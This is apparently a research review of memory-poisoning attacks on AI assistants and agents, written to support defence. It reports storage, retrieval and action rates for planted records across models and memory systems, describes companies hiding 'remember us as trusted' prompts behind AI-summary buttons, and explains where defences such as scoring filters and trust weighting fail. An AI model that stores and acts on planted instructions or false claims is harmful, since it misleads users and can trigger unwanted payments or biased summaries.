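In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately for six models. They planted text in documents from 15 sources, including news articles and legal filings. The text was designed to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. An automated search had refined the text by testing variants and using the failures to improve it.

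Of the 700 combinations of document and invented fact, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says and 200 to change what it does with its tools. To test the later stages, the researchers put planted records in each model's memory and started new sessions without the original document. The table gives percentages for the 500 combinations meant to change what the assistant says, when the model managed its own memory and the later conversation was on a related subject. The last column is the product of the other three.

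| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 78 |

The researchers' own combined estimates are similar, from 41.0% to 73.9%. GPT-5.5 stored planted records more often than any other model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was more exposed overall because it acted on them more often.

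Results for the second group varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of these records and GPT-5.4 stored 97.0%. The combined success rate ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. When the later task was unrelated to the planted record, the attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases in the first group and 5% in the second.

The software around the model also made a large difference. When a separate program decided what to save, the storage rate in the first group fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer planted records in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

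Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the planted records, and Kimi stored 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that these attacks work on real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

### What happens over many sessions

Yang and colleagues followed agents for longer in MemoryDojo, a benchmark of 155 sequences, each with 3 to 60 tasks. They planted text in a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks such as banking and travel planning. The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted. Memora, the only system not described earlier, links extracted facts to the original episodes.

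| Memory system | Simple text | Text refined for that system | Memory already holding a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Attacks rarely failed at the storage step. Every system except Mem0 stored at least part of the planted text in more than 95% of runs. With the simple text, A-MEM retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 23.4% of those. Graphiti retrieved it in 33.4% of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that omitted it.

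For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, so each search had more records to match besides the planted one. These runs also mixed tasks from several fields, which lowered the rates further. A news agent's memory would hold far more records, but an attacker interested in one subject needs the planted record to appear only when someone asks about that subject.

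An attack that succeeds on few tasks can still be a serious risk, since one wrong payment may be enough to do harm. With Memora and a long history, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Planted records can also multiply, because an agent that follows one and then saves an account of what it did stores the attacker's aim a second time. With the refined text, A-MEM retrieved at least one such copy in 63% of the tasks in which it retrieved planted material, and only copies in 13% of them.

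### Agents that store and retrieve eagerly

Dash and colleagues describe four ways an agent comes to store something. Text can contain a direct request to store something, or the agent can have standing instructions to save anything useful. The software can also summarise a session when the context window fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. An agent that follows the news relies mainly on standing instructions and session summaries.

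They built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and tested two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. In the table, "acted on" is the percentage of stored records that affected a later session.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on |
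|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all attacks | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| Plausible false facts with no instruction | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives an overall rate of about 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. For plausible false facts, which are closest to false news, the overall rates are 0.5% and 27%.

Dash and colleagues conclude that eagerly writing and retrieving memories helps an agent with long tasks but also makes it more exposed to attack. Their experiment supports the claim about attacks, though the two agents may differ in other ways that affect the results. They didn't measure how well either agent handled long tasks.

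A news agent can't easily avoid this trade-off, because it has to store a lot of text from strangers without being asked. A model that summarises a session also tends to treat repeated claims as important. When an attack exploited this, OpenClaw stored the planted claim in 45.1% of cases and Hermes in 85.2%. Claims recur in the news even when nobody is attacking, and the Pravda network could benefit from this without any hidden instructions.

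### Companies that already try it

The best evidence of real use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts designed to influence what an assistant remembers, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons and links that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or, in some cases, to store its advertising copy.

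All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website probably helped the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts and gave no figure for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the record. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The method also needed a click from the user, unlike an attack on an agent that reads pages by itself.

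In one of Microsoft's hypothetical examples, an assistant has stored that a certain news outlet is the most reliable. Its daily summary may then take every headline from that outlet, while the user believes they are getting a balanced overview. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments below its articles, which anyone can write.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia judged that, as of early November 2026, attackers still weren't using memory poisoning widely and most demonstrations came from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, which concern businesses promoting themselves. But Kasabji added that an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are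 rare than it would be for most other kinds of attack.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. Combined with a general warning, this cut the share of planted records stored in the first group from 99.8% to 1.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 3.4% for Kimi K2.6, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 68.2%. A warning refined by automated search initially kept every model at or below 6.2%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to that warning, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%.

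A news agent couldn't use the strict version of this defence, because its job is to store information from outside text. It would need a narrower rule under which a web page can add claims about the world but can't add user preferences, standing instructions or judgements about which sources to trust. The record about the ferry company's press office would break that rule.

Programs that detect prompt injection offer only partial protection. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as direct commands, but 43% of attacks without them. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

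In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory agents through emails and calendar invitations. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages, and about 60% of the attacks succeeded. In the strictest version of their defence, one model scores each possible memory on seven criteria, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model checks for signs that the message manipulated the first. Another check screens memories again at retrieval and treats them as data, not commands.

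With both checks, average attack success fell below 12% on three models and to 20% on the small Llama 3.1 8B. The checks lowered answer quality only slightly. For A-MEM, the score for how closely answers matched the reference text fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in this test didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get around it.

Checks on single records can also miss attacks that combine several harmless-looking records, or that use a record with no effect until a particular occasion arises. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases. Without a defence, the attacks changed the behaviour of ten models in 55% to 67% of cases. Checking each new record for consistency before storage worked fairly well when one record did all the harm, but failed much more often against combined or delayed attacks.

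**How defences affect ordinary use.** *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations. Together they increased token use by 4.5%, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. However, a filter that judged memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. Of 50 such decisions checked, only 2 were justified, and 26 had removed a memory relevant to the question. The filter judged each memory without the question or the original conversation, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both. That would probably help with news too, since a short record such as "19 dead" is hard to judge without context.

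MemLineage lets an agent keep a suspicious record but prevents it from sending money or email because of that record. It stopped every attack in its developers' small tests. However, nearly everything in a news memory comes from the web, so the agent would have to refuse or ask about nearly every sensitive action based on news.

**Review and approval.** Kasabji recommends reviewing low-trust memories and letting them expire, and having a person approve payments, contracts and other actions that are hard to reverse. The IT Pro article gives no measurements for either. Approval is practical for rare actions but not for storing memories. If an agent reads 2,800 articles a day and asks its user about one in a hundred, the user gets 28 requests a day. Most users would probably soon approve them without reading them.

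**Restoring an earlier state.** An operator who discovers a planted record can delete it, but copies may remain, as they did in A-MEM. Restoring a version of the memory from before the agent read the page removes the copies too, along with everything the agent has learned since. If the discovery takes 30 days, the agent has to reread about 84,000 articles, leaving out the harmful page. At the $20 to $60 a day estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, that costs $600 to $1,800. Provenance links could reduce the work by identifying the records that the agent derived from the harmful page.

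### Would any of this stop a false death toll?

Suppose a page states that 40 people died on the ferry but contains no instructions, not even hidden ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested attacks of this kind on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. For each of 120 questions about long chat histories, a model wrote three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated a wrong answer.

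Aegis screens every record before storing it. It caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false records. These made up only 1.2% of the memory, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a false statement from a true one, and a screen would already need the right answer to tell them apart.

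The scoring system from Torres and colleagues would probably let the toll through as well. It first rejects anything that could redirect the agent's behaviour, which a death toll wouldn't normally do. It then calculates

$$F = 0.6\,C + 0.4\,N,$$

where $C$ is the average score for sensitivity and source, and $N$ is the average for contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future usefulness. The system rejects a memory if $F$ is below 0.4. Give the toll zero for its unknown source, zero because it contradicts other records, and zero because the agent can't verify it. It still gets full marks for the other three, so $C$ and $N$ are both 0.5 and $F$ is 0.5. The later screen at retrieval might remove the toll, because it excludes unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. But it would exclude a true first report from an unknown local site for the same reason.

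The other defences also do little against a false claim like this:

| Defence | Effect on the false toll |
|---|---|
| Separating facts from instructions | None, because the toll has the form of a fact |
| Limiting what a memory may trigger | Can block a payment or booking based on it, but not a wrong answer |
| Asking the user | Little, because the user doesn't know the toll either |
| Restoring an earlier state | Removes it, but only after someone notices the mistake |
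| Holding the record for confirmation | Can stop it if no independent source repeats it |

Aegis also tries to favour trusted sources when it searches. It adds up several scores for each record, including similarity to the question with weight $w_s$ and trust with weight $w_t$. On its scale, trusted records in this test had a trust score of 0.7 and untrusted ones had 0. If everything else is equal, an untrusted record can outrank a trusted one only if its similarity is higher by more than

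$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the standard weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin is 0.175. The false records repeated the wording of the questions, so their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the true records. The defence therefore had almost no effect, and accuracy was 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the trust term switched off and with these stronger weights.

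| What the memory contained | Trust term off | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|
| False untrusted records; everything else trusted | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| The same, but with many harmless untrusted records too | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| No false records; the right answers in untrusted records | 85.8 | 4.2 |

The second row probably overstates the benefit, because the harmless untrusted records never contained an answer, so removing them made the search easier. In the third row, the stronger weights excluded every record with the right answer from the results. In most of the remaining answers, the system reported that it didn't know, which is at least safer than giving a false answer.

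Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of search results that come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those results' scores, but hasn't built or tested this. In a news memory, either method needs finer trust labels. If every record comes from the web and has the same trust score, the trust term doesn't affect the ranking. If known agencies score higher than local papers, weighting trust heavily could hide a report of an accident that only a local paper covered.

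Holding the record for confirmation seems the most promising defence, although none of these studies tested it on news. It would keep the toll of 40 out of ordinary answers, but it would also delay true reports. On Monday, every article about the ferry came from one agency, so the agent would have to treat the agency's toll of 12 as unconfirmed too. If a user asked that evening, the agent could still say that one news agency had reported 12 deaths and no other source had confirmed the figure.
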